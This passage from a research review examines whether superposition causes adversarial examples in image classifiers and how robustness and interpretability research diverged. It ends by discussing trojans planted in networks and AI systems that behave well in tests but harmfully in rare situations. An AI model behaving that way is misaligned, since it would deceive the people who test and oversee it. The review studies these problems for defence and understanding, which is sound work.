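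Casper considered his objection about network shape the most important. If narrow layers force more superposition, a deep and narrow network should be easier to fool than a shallow and wide one with the same accuracy and number of parameters. He cited work by Huang and colleagues that found the reverse. The other researcher saw no reason to expect more superposition in the narrow network if both learned the same features with the same number of units. Casper answered that each thin layer still has to carry the same information in fewer units. They did not resolve the disagreement, and nobody had measured superposition in those networks. The finding weakens the claim that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, since something else about depth or width evidently mattered more in those networks, but superposition could still be one cause.

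### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, tried to go beyond correlation by changing superposition and observing robustness, then doing the reverse. They trained 30 toy networks, each with 100 features and 20 hidden units, on data of varying sparsity. They then attacked each network with perturbations limited to 10% of the average input norm. Each attack took a single step along the gradient, after adding a little noise to avoid the vanishing gradients of inactive rectifiers. Networks with more features per dimension were generally easier to attack.

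Changing the sparsity changes the test data as well as the network, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argued that this should work against their result, because sparse inputs leave fewer rectifiers active for an attack to pass through. In a second experiment that did not depend on changing the data, they trained new networks at the same sparsity levels on equal parts ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks were harder to attack and had fewer features per dimension. In a pair they examined closely, features interfered with each other about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. This partly addresses Casper's first objection, since the data contained 100 features in both cases. However, the robust networks also represented fewer of those features, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of overlap from the effect of the number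 of features.

Two results show that vulnerability depends on more than the number of features per dimension. Vulnerability dropped sharply at the sparsity where the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. This is probably because each feature then interferes with only one other, and the rectifier removes the resulting negative signal. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjectured that some arrangements of the same number of features are easier to attack than others.

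Gorton and Lewis also studied a real network, using versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against L2 attacks of different sizes. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They reasoned that more superposition should make this harder, because the layer would have more features and more of them would be active at once. With the number of active directions fixed at 8, 16 or 32, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

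Gorton and Lewis wrote that they could think of no way for robustness to lower the error except by reducing superposition. Another possibility is that a robust network ignores much of the fine detail in an image, so its activations vary in fewer directions. A few dictionary entries would then describe them well, however much the features overlap. Nobody has a method for directly changing the superposition of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could not test whether less superposition would make ResNet-18 more robust. The evidence that reducing superposition causes robustness comes only from toy networks.

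They also counted how many dictionary entries were active for ordinary and attacked images, using 100,000 images in each condition.

| Part of ResNet-18 | Ordinary images | Fast gradient sign method | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

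Projected gradient descent almost tripled the number of autoencoder entries used in the last stage, as one would expect if the attack works by activating many interfering features. But an autoencoder may need more entries to describe any activations unlike those it was trained on. Ruling this out would require comparing the attacked images with equally unusual images that do not fool the network.

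Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples, and they list six known phenomena that it could explain. The hardest to explain is an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network trained on adversarial images with the wrong labels learned to classify ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features. The five-feature example makes this plausible. Its network's score for class 2 is usually right on sparse inputs, but a small change to the input can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues counted any function of the image as a feature, so by their definition this score is a useful, non-robust feature. A new network could learn it from the attacked images. The two explanations are therefore compatible. Ilyas and colleagues describe what an attacker exploits in the data, while superposition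 is one way a network can turn several robust inputs into a non-robust score.

### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues tested how well the overlaps predict particular attacks. In their artificial task, each class has one or more inputs that count as evidence for it, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence, so they could recompute the correct answer after every attack and count only the real errors. They trained five networks of each size and used cosine similarity to compare the changes found by projected gradient descent with those given by the formula for the best attack. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

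| Classes | Hidden dimensions | Similarity to the formula | Similarity of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the formula and projected gradient descent should nearly agree in a linear network whether or not the features overlap. The formula gives the gradient of the margin, and projected gradient descent follows a closely related gradient.

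Their other experiments are better evidence. When the hidden layer had one dimension per class, the network kept the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at every budget they tried produced no adversarial example. In another test, they forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest while the others overlapped. Attacks between the overlapping classes did not change that class's inputs. This bears on Casper's first objection, because the attacker could have changed those inputs but would have gained nothing by it. Superposition is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples in these networks. Removing it eliminated them partly because the task was designed so that a network without overlap can compute the correct answer exactly, which is not guaranteed for photographs.

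Stevinson and colleagues also used the formula to explain why attacks transfer. The formula depends only on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them, so if one network's arrangement is a rotated copy of another's, the best attack on both is the same. Whether separately trained networks learn the same arrangement depends on the data. When the inputs were independent, the networks placed the classes in different orders, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in pairs that were active together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

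This offers an explanation for the shared failures that Szegedy and colleagues found in networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Their finding does not favour superposition over non-robust features, however, because both explanations predict that adversarial examples will transfer between networks.

For image classifiers, the researchers trained vision transformers from scratch on four sets of photographs and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. If an attack makes the model classify a truck as a car, the overlaps between class directions predict its effect on the scores for the other classes. In one example, the attack lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The next table gives the average correlation between the predicted and actual effects, excluding the original and target classes because any successful attack has to affect them.

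| Dimensions per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | TinyImageNet | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 58.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 79.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 87.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 89.3% |

The correlation is lower in wider layers, as the theory predicts. But the highest correlation comes from a classifier with only two dimensions for ten classes, which misclassifies four in ten images. With so few dimensions, any movement towards one class must change the other scores in a nearly fixed pattern. In the most accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, the overlaps explain little of the attack's effect on other classes. Some ordinary classifiers also have fewer dimensions than classes. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet scores from 512 numbers.

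Overlap can also arise without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers that had none and increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. This reduced the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations from 29 to 6, and raised the correlation between attacks and overlaps from 0.14 to 0.79. They concluded that ordinary regularization may inadvertently create vulnerabilities. The higher correlation shows that attacks follow the overlaps more closely, but not that they need smaller changes to succeed.

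The results for transformers also do not explain why an almost invisible change to the pixels can move the last layer's activations so far. They concern only that layer, where overlaps determine which scores move together. Overlaps in earlier layers might explain this, but testing the idea would require first finding the features in those layers. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition a "sufficient (though not necessary)" condition for vulnerability. They expect attacks to use whichever weakness needs the smallest change, so superposition may matter most in networks that are short of capacity.

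### Adversarial training can add features

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (August 2024), Bereska listed superposition as one of five theories of adversarial examples, more than one of which could be true. He proposed measuring superposition in networks with different levels of robustness. He and his colleagues published such measurements in December 2025, and the results contradicted the simple version of the theory.

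They began with a measure that works on real networks. Each dictionary entry i of a sparse autoencoder receives a share p_i of the total activation over many images. The number of effective features is

F = exp( −Σ p_i log p_i )

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If one entry has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6, so rarely used entries count for less. Dividing F by the number of units gives the level of superposition, and values above 1 mean that features have to share dimensions. In toy networks where the true level was known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

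If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that it sometimes did and sometimes had the opposite effect. The number of effective features rose to as much as twice its original level on tasks with two classes, but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. The effect also depended on the size of the network. Networks with one hidden layer of eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late layers. When the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width, the late layers no longer gained features.

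Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes: adversarial training adds defensive features to networks with spare capacity and removes features from networks short of it. They could not explain some results that did not fit this pattern. Moderate adversarial training sometimes added features that stronger training then removed, and networks for two classes occasionally had fewer features than networks for three. They also warn that their feature counts depend on the quality of the autoencoder and are useful mainly for comparisons.

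The findings refute the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They are weaker evidence against the idea that overlaps cause vulnerability. The measure counts features but ignores the angles between them, and the antipodal pairs in the toy networks suggest that these angles matter a great deal. A wide layer can also gain features and still have fewer features than units, which is not superposition by the paper's definition. The changes in feature count are relative to an ordinarily trained network, so they do not show whether the count rose above the number of units.

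Both results for ResNet-18 may be right. Gorton and Lewis used networks trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes require much more capacity than CIFAR-10's ten, so one would expect adversarial training to reduce superposition in those networks. But the two teams also measured superposition differently, and nobody has applied both measures to the same networks.

The increase in features also complicates Gorton and Lewis's explanation that robust networks have more readable gradients and units because they have less superposition. If a network can become more robust while representing more features, its gradients and units may instead become more readable because of which features it represents.

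### Which features a robust network drops

Elimadi, an independent researcher, examined that possibility for the networks that do lose features in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), using the same toy networks as Gorton and Lewis. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer to fit into the same space.

Elimadi first trained networks on 100 similar features and found that adversarial training made them drop more features than ordinary training did. This held at the four sparsity levels in the paper, from 0.78 to 0.90, but he chose that range because the effect was consistent there. At a sparsity of 0.98 or more, both kinds of network kept every feature. The paper also reports that the dropped features interfered more with the others. However, the printed formula compares the 20 hidden units with one another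 instead of the 100 features, so it is unclear what the reported values measure.

In the main experiment, Elimadi labeled the features in advance, multiplying 30 by 6 and calling them robust, and multiplying the other 70 by 0.2 and calling them non-robust. After adversarial training, the networks had dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

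Much of this result probably comes from the choice of feature sizes. The attack budget was 10% of the average length of an input, and the 30 large features account for nearly all of that length. At a sparsity of 0.90, the budget is roughly 0.9, while a small feature is never larger than 0.2. An attacker could erase every small feature in a typical input with about half the budget, so the network gains little by representing them. Losing a small feature also adds little to the training loss, because the loss is the squared error, which makes a large feature about 900 times as important.

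The experiment still shows that adversarial training caused the loss, because ordinary training kept the small features when they were sparse enough. It does not show that adversarial training removed them because they were non-robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, for whom a non-robust feature must help to predict a label. These networks have no labels to predict. Elimadi acknowledges that his version is an approximation and that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio between the two sizes. A fairer test would be the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which many weak features together predict a class better than one strong feature does. Repeating the experiment with more hidden units would also help, because networks with 100 features and only 20 dimensions are always short of capacity. Bereska and colleagues had already found that adversarial training removes features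 under that condition.

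## How separate the two fields were, and what each lost

Researchers who study superposition treat adversarial examples and unreadable units as possible effects of one cause. The two fields had overlapped much more in their people than in the questions they asked or the kinds of evidence they accepted.

### Citation clusters and paper counts

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, maintains a map of the scientific literature that groups papers by their citations. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched the map for work on robustness and interpretability. They found one cluster of 4,406 papers almost entirely about adversarial examples and another of 3,521 mainly about interpretability. The robustness clusters contained almost nothing from before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015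 and grew rapidly from around 2017. Interpretability also grew quickly in the second half of the decade. The United States led in both fields, but Chinese researchers expanded rapidly in robustness and published far less on interpretability, where the European Union came a close second.

In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) used a later version of the map and again found adversarial attacks and explainable machine learning in different clusters. They also identified the papers that 18 clusters of research on trustworthy AI cited most. Six of the top ten appear in earlier sections of this report.

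| Paper | Cluster | Citations from the 18 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Explainable machine learning | 4,364 |
| Carlini and Wagner (2016) | Adversarial attacks | 4,139 |
| Szegedy and colleagues (2013) | Adversarial attacks | 3,674 |
| Grad-CAM | Explainable machine learning | 3,070 |
| SHAP | Explainable machine learning | 2,761 |
| Mądry and colleagues (2017) | Adversarial attacks | 2,669 |

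The paper by Szegedy and colleagues was as much about interpreting units as about fooling classifiers. It matched only one of Toney and Probasco's search terms, "interpretable", but its citations placed it among papers on attacks.

These clusters are limited evidence that the two fields were separate, because the map assigns each paper to one cluster and so draws a boundary even where many citations cross it. Toney and Probasco plotted the citations between clusters and described the clusters as strongly connected, but their plot links two clusters with as few as five citations between them in a year. Neither study reports what share of citations crosses between these two fields, and a brief search found no other study that does. Toner and Acharya called their analysis exploratory.

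Other citation studies cover only one of the two fields. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) examines the influence of interpretability within language processing, and *Explaining Explanations* (2018) describes a network analysis of 289 core papers on explainable AI and 12,412 papers that cite them. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) finds that explainability researchers in different disciplines "do not often interact or share venues". A gap between explainability and robustness researchers may therefore not be unusual.

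The size of the adversarial machine learning literature probably caused some of the separation. Carlini (2019), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, put the number of papers at over 1,000, with more than one new paper a day. His public list had reached 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The university's continuation of the list adds 2,806 papers up to 1 September 2026, or about eight a day. It uses a classifier to select papers and includes related subjects such as data poisoning and attacks on language models, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, nobody can read eight papers a day and also keep up with a second field. The list also includes Elimadi's paper on superposition and another on fooling auditors who use explainable AI, so even the list does not separate the two fields cleanly.

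### Shared authors, different standards of proof

Several people worked in both fields throughout. Dumitru Erhan used gradient ascent to visualize units in 2009, co-wrote the paper that introduced adversarial examples in 2013, and helped develop the ROAR test of saliency maps in 2018. Rob Fergus co-wrote the most cited paper in Toner and Acharya's interpretability clusters and one of the two most cited in their robustness clusters. Ian Goodfellow and Justin Gilmer, both known for work on adversarial examples, co-wrote "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps". Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, employed Goodfellow, Gilmer and Carlini as well as Chris Olah and other visualization researchers.

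The overlap extended beyond Google. Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Mądry, at MIT, studied the readable gradients of robust networks. They also joined Carlini, Goodfellow and several others in writing *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences published in the same year as the MIT group's paper on non-robust features. The two fields therefore did not separate completely, although we cannot infer from the careers of prominent researchers what a typical author of a defence or a saliency method read.

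The two fields diverged more in their research questions. Carlini's 2018 reading list for newcomers described adversarial examples as "evasion attacks" and grouped papers under headings such as "Attacks" and "Defenses". Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had been "mostly preoccupied" with security risks. Their own review used adversarial examples to understand neural networks. Attack papers normally keep every altered pixel within the valid brightness range, partly because a defender could otherwise detect the attack by checking for impossible values. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues mostly dropped this requirement because they were not trying to evade a defender.

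The two fields also differed in how a claim could be proved wrong. A robustness claim fails as soon as someone finds a successful attack within the stated budget. No comparable event could refute a saliency map or a picture of a unit, and many authors did not look for one. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works and complained that many had only inspected a method's results. They called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive".

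Räuker and colleagues believed their survey was the first to cover several connections between interpretability and other subjects, including adversarial robustness. If they were right, researchers had been slow to bring the results together, although Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had covered some of the same ground two years earlier. Even the Räuker survey left adversarial techniques and input attribution outside its main scope and discussed the links with robustness mostly in a single paragraph.

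### Did robustness research lose an explanation?

Robustness researchers may have taken longer to explain adversarial examples because they were busy developing attacks and defenses. The delay was a real loss only if they could have found the explanation earlier and it was worth having.

There is some evidence that research into why adversarial examples exist was delayed. The relabelling experiment that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019 needs an ordinary network, an attack that follows gradients and a second round of training. Researchers had all of these by 2014, though the experiment's most informative control also needed a robust network. But researchers had never dropped the question. Goodfellow and his colleagues designed a defence to test the linear explanation, and Carlini's 2019 talk covered "fundamental research investigating why adversarial examples exist". In a keynote to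 a security workshop that year, Carlini described breaking a defence as useful but "teaching a lesson" as better.

It is harder to show that an earlier explanation would have made networks more robust. The best classifiers on RobustBench rank highest because of adversarial training on more images, not because of a theory of non-robust features or superposition. If a defence designed from such a theory beat adversarial training with the same compute, that would be good evidence that the delay had held back progress on robustness. No one has built such a defence yet, so the known loss is mainly in understanding.

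Robustness researchers may also have missed the internal features that attacks exploit. They did make pictures of networks, but of a different kind. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe how to draw a flat slice through the space of images around a photograph x. One chooses two perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂ and plots the predicted class

V(α₁, α₂) = f(x + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂)

for a range of values of α₁ and α₂. If both directions are random, the boundary with other classes usually lies far from the photograph. Other directions bring it very close, and it can look sharply curved in one slice and almost flat in another. Such pictures locate the changes to an image that alter the network's answer, but they do not identify the patterns inside the network that respond to those changes.

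The separation probably mattered little for measuring robustness to small perturbations, since an attack can follow the gradient without any understanding of the features. It mattered more for attacks that ignore the usual limits on how much an image may change. For example, a search among tiny pixel changes would never have produced a handwritten label that fools CLIP. Räuker and colleagues also cite two studies in which researchers built attacks from units that respond to several unrelated things. The most convincing evidence of a loss would be a serious weakness that people found by studying features, and that strong optimization had failed to find with the same freedom to change the image.

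### Did visualization research lose its critics?

The evidence of a loss is stronger for visualization. Guided backpropagation appeared in 2014, but Adebayo and colleagues did not show that it failed the random-weights test until 2018. Researchers could have run that test in 2014, since it required only a trained classifier.

However, separation from robustness research does not explain the delay very well. Comparing a trained network with a random one is an ordinary scientific control, and Shalizi, who was not interested in attacks, had asked for a similar control in 2014. Robustness researchers also had little to offer at the time, because adaptive attacks were still rare in their papers. Both fields tested their methods badly until Athalye and colleagues published their critique, in the same year as the sanity checks.

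The comparison is fairer for the years after 2018. Adaptive attacks had become routine in defence papers by 2020, but in 2022 Räuker and colleagues were still asking interpretability researchers to take basic precautions, such as testing explanations on tasks chosen at random or by an adversary. For example, someone who claims to explain the circuits in a network should try to explain randomly chosen units, including those that did not look promising.

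Part of this difference came from the problems being studied. People can judge whether an attack has succeeded because they agree that a photograph shows a cat, but they have no agreed correct saliency map to compare with a new one. Casper and colleagues had to plant trojans in a network to score tools against known answers. To measure what visualization lost, someone would have to count how many published conclusions rested on maps that later failed a test, and how many of those were wrong. Guided backpropagation's failure alone is not enough to establish either count, because a bad method can still support a true conclusion.

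Visualization researchers had already been reminded that a readable picture can leave out patterns the model uses. Olah and Schubert compared the noise in their images with adversarial examples, then chose to filter it out. But visualization researchers seem not to have discussed later evidence that such patterns help networks classify photographs. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper gave this as an example of a finding that is not usually "talked about among the same people who talk about interpretability tools".

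To show that filtering did harm, we would need a case in which someone trusted a clean picture and missed a fault that the discarded patterns would have revealed. The closest case is the trojan benchmark, where Olah and Schubert's method had no convincing success. But ordinary adversarial patches, which keep the unreadable patterns, were not among the best tools there either, so filtering may not have been the reason.

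Filan also questioned how much the unreadable patterns limit human understanding. A pattern in mathematics can look random until someone finds a proof that explains it, and the same might happen with non-robust features. Casper agreed that this was possible if researchers changed the basic terms they use to describe a network. He objected to relying on what people can look at and easily put into words.

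### The case for specialization

Each field also gained from concentrating on a narrow problem. Fixed budgets and a few standard datasets let robustness researchers make claims that others could check, and the robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 has barely changed after years of stronger attacks. But some testing was still unreliable. In *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?*, Carlini complained that leading conferences were still accepting defences that worked only by obstructing gradient descent. The researchers who proposed these defences knew about this flaw and argued at length that their own work did not have it.

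Attribution researchers produced methods that people in other fields could use without becoming experts on neural networks. *Multiplex coupling* (2026), a citation analysis of 3,488 articles on explainable AI, traces the spread of one visual explanation method for convolutional networks into medical imaging and agriculture. A method's popularity doesn't make its attribution maps accurate, but attribution has helped people find real faults, such as the gender bias in the classifier of doctors and nurses.

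Much of the later joint work also depended on tools that nobody had in 2015. Engstrom and colleagues could make readable pictures without filters because other researchers had learned, through years of work on attacks and defences, to train robust networks. Casper described a similar progression in adversarial patches, which became easier for people to interpret as image generators improved, most recently with diffusion models. Estimating superposition in ordinary classifiers required sparse autoencoders, which came into wide use only in the 2020s.

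Researchers might have developed some of these tools sooner if the two fields had been more united. Four years passed between Goodfellow and colleagues' observation about clearer filters and the MIT group's detailed study. But the robust networks of 2014 resisted little more than a single-step attack, so it is unclear how much anyone could have built on the observation then.

### Whether the two studies are inseparable

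Casper told Filan that the study of interpretability and the study of adversaries are "inextricably connected", and that the space between them is "very neglected". He works in that space, so he has a stake in calling it important, but he can point to specific links. More robust networks tend to be more interpretable, and vice versa. Researchers can use interpretability tools to design attacks, and use attacks to learn what a network responds to. The survey by Räuker and colleagues, which Casper co-wrote, lists the same connections.

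Casper also linked the two fields through the problem of AI systems that behave well in tests but harmfully in rare situations. He considered two approaches uniquely suited to this problem: studying a network's internal mechanisms, and latent adversarial training, which attacks the network's internal activations instead of its input. Trojans are a simple version of the same problem. Casper described finding a trojan as an interpretability problem and removing it as a robustness problem.

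"Inextricably" is too strong as a description of how people work. Researchers can measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack without interpreting any of a network's units, and Selvaraju and colleagues found the bias in their classifier without attacking it. The link between robustness and readable gradients could also have a simpler cause, since adversarial training and penalties on large gradients both limit how sharply a network can respond to changes in its input.

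The claim is more persuasive as a standard for a complete explanation. Filan cited a program that researchers had trained to beat the strongest Go-playing systems. It generally played poorly, and he thought a beginner could defeat it after a day or two of lessons. But its strategy exploited a weakness in those systems, and a decent human player could copy that strategy. An explanation that described the systems' normal play perfectly but didn't reveal this weakness would have left out something important.

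Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt a definition that leads to a similar conclusion. They count a network as understood if people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. Arbitrary inputs include adversarial ones. The paper also requires validation after dividing a network into parts and describing what each part does.

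Yet none of the review's section headings mentions robustness or adversarial examples. The closest is a section on red-teaming (searching for inputs that make a system produce unsafe outputs), described there as one possible application of interpretability. Casper, one of the review's 29 authors, would also use such attacks to check whether an interpretation is right.
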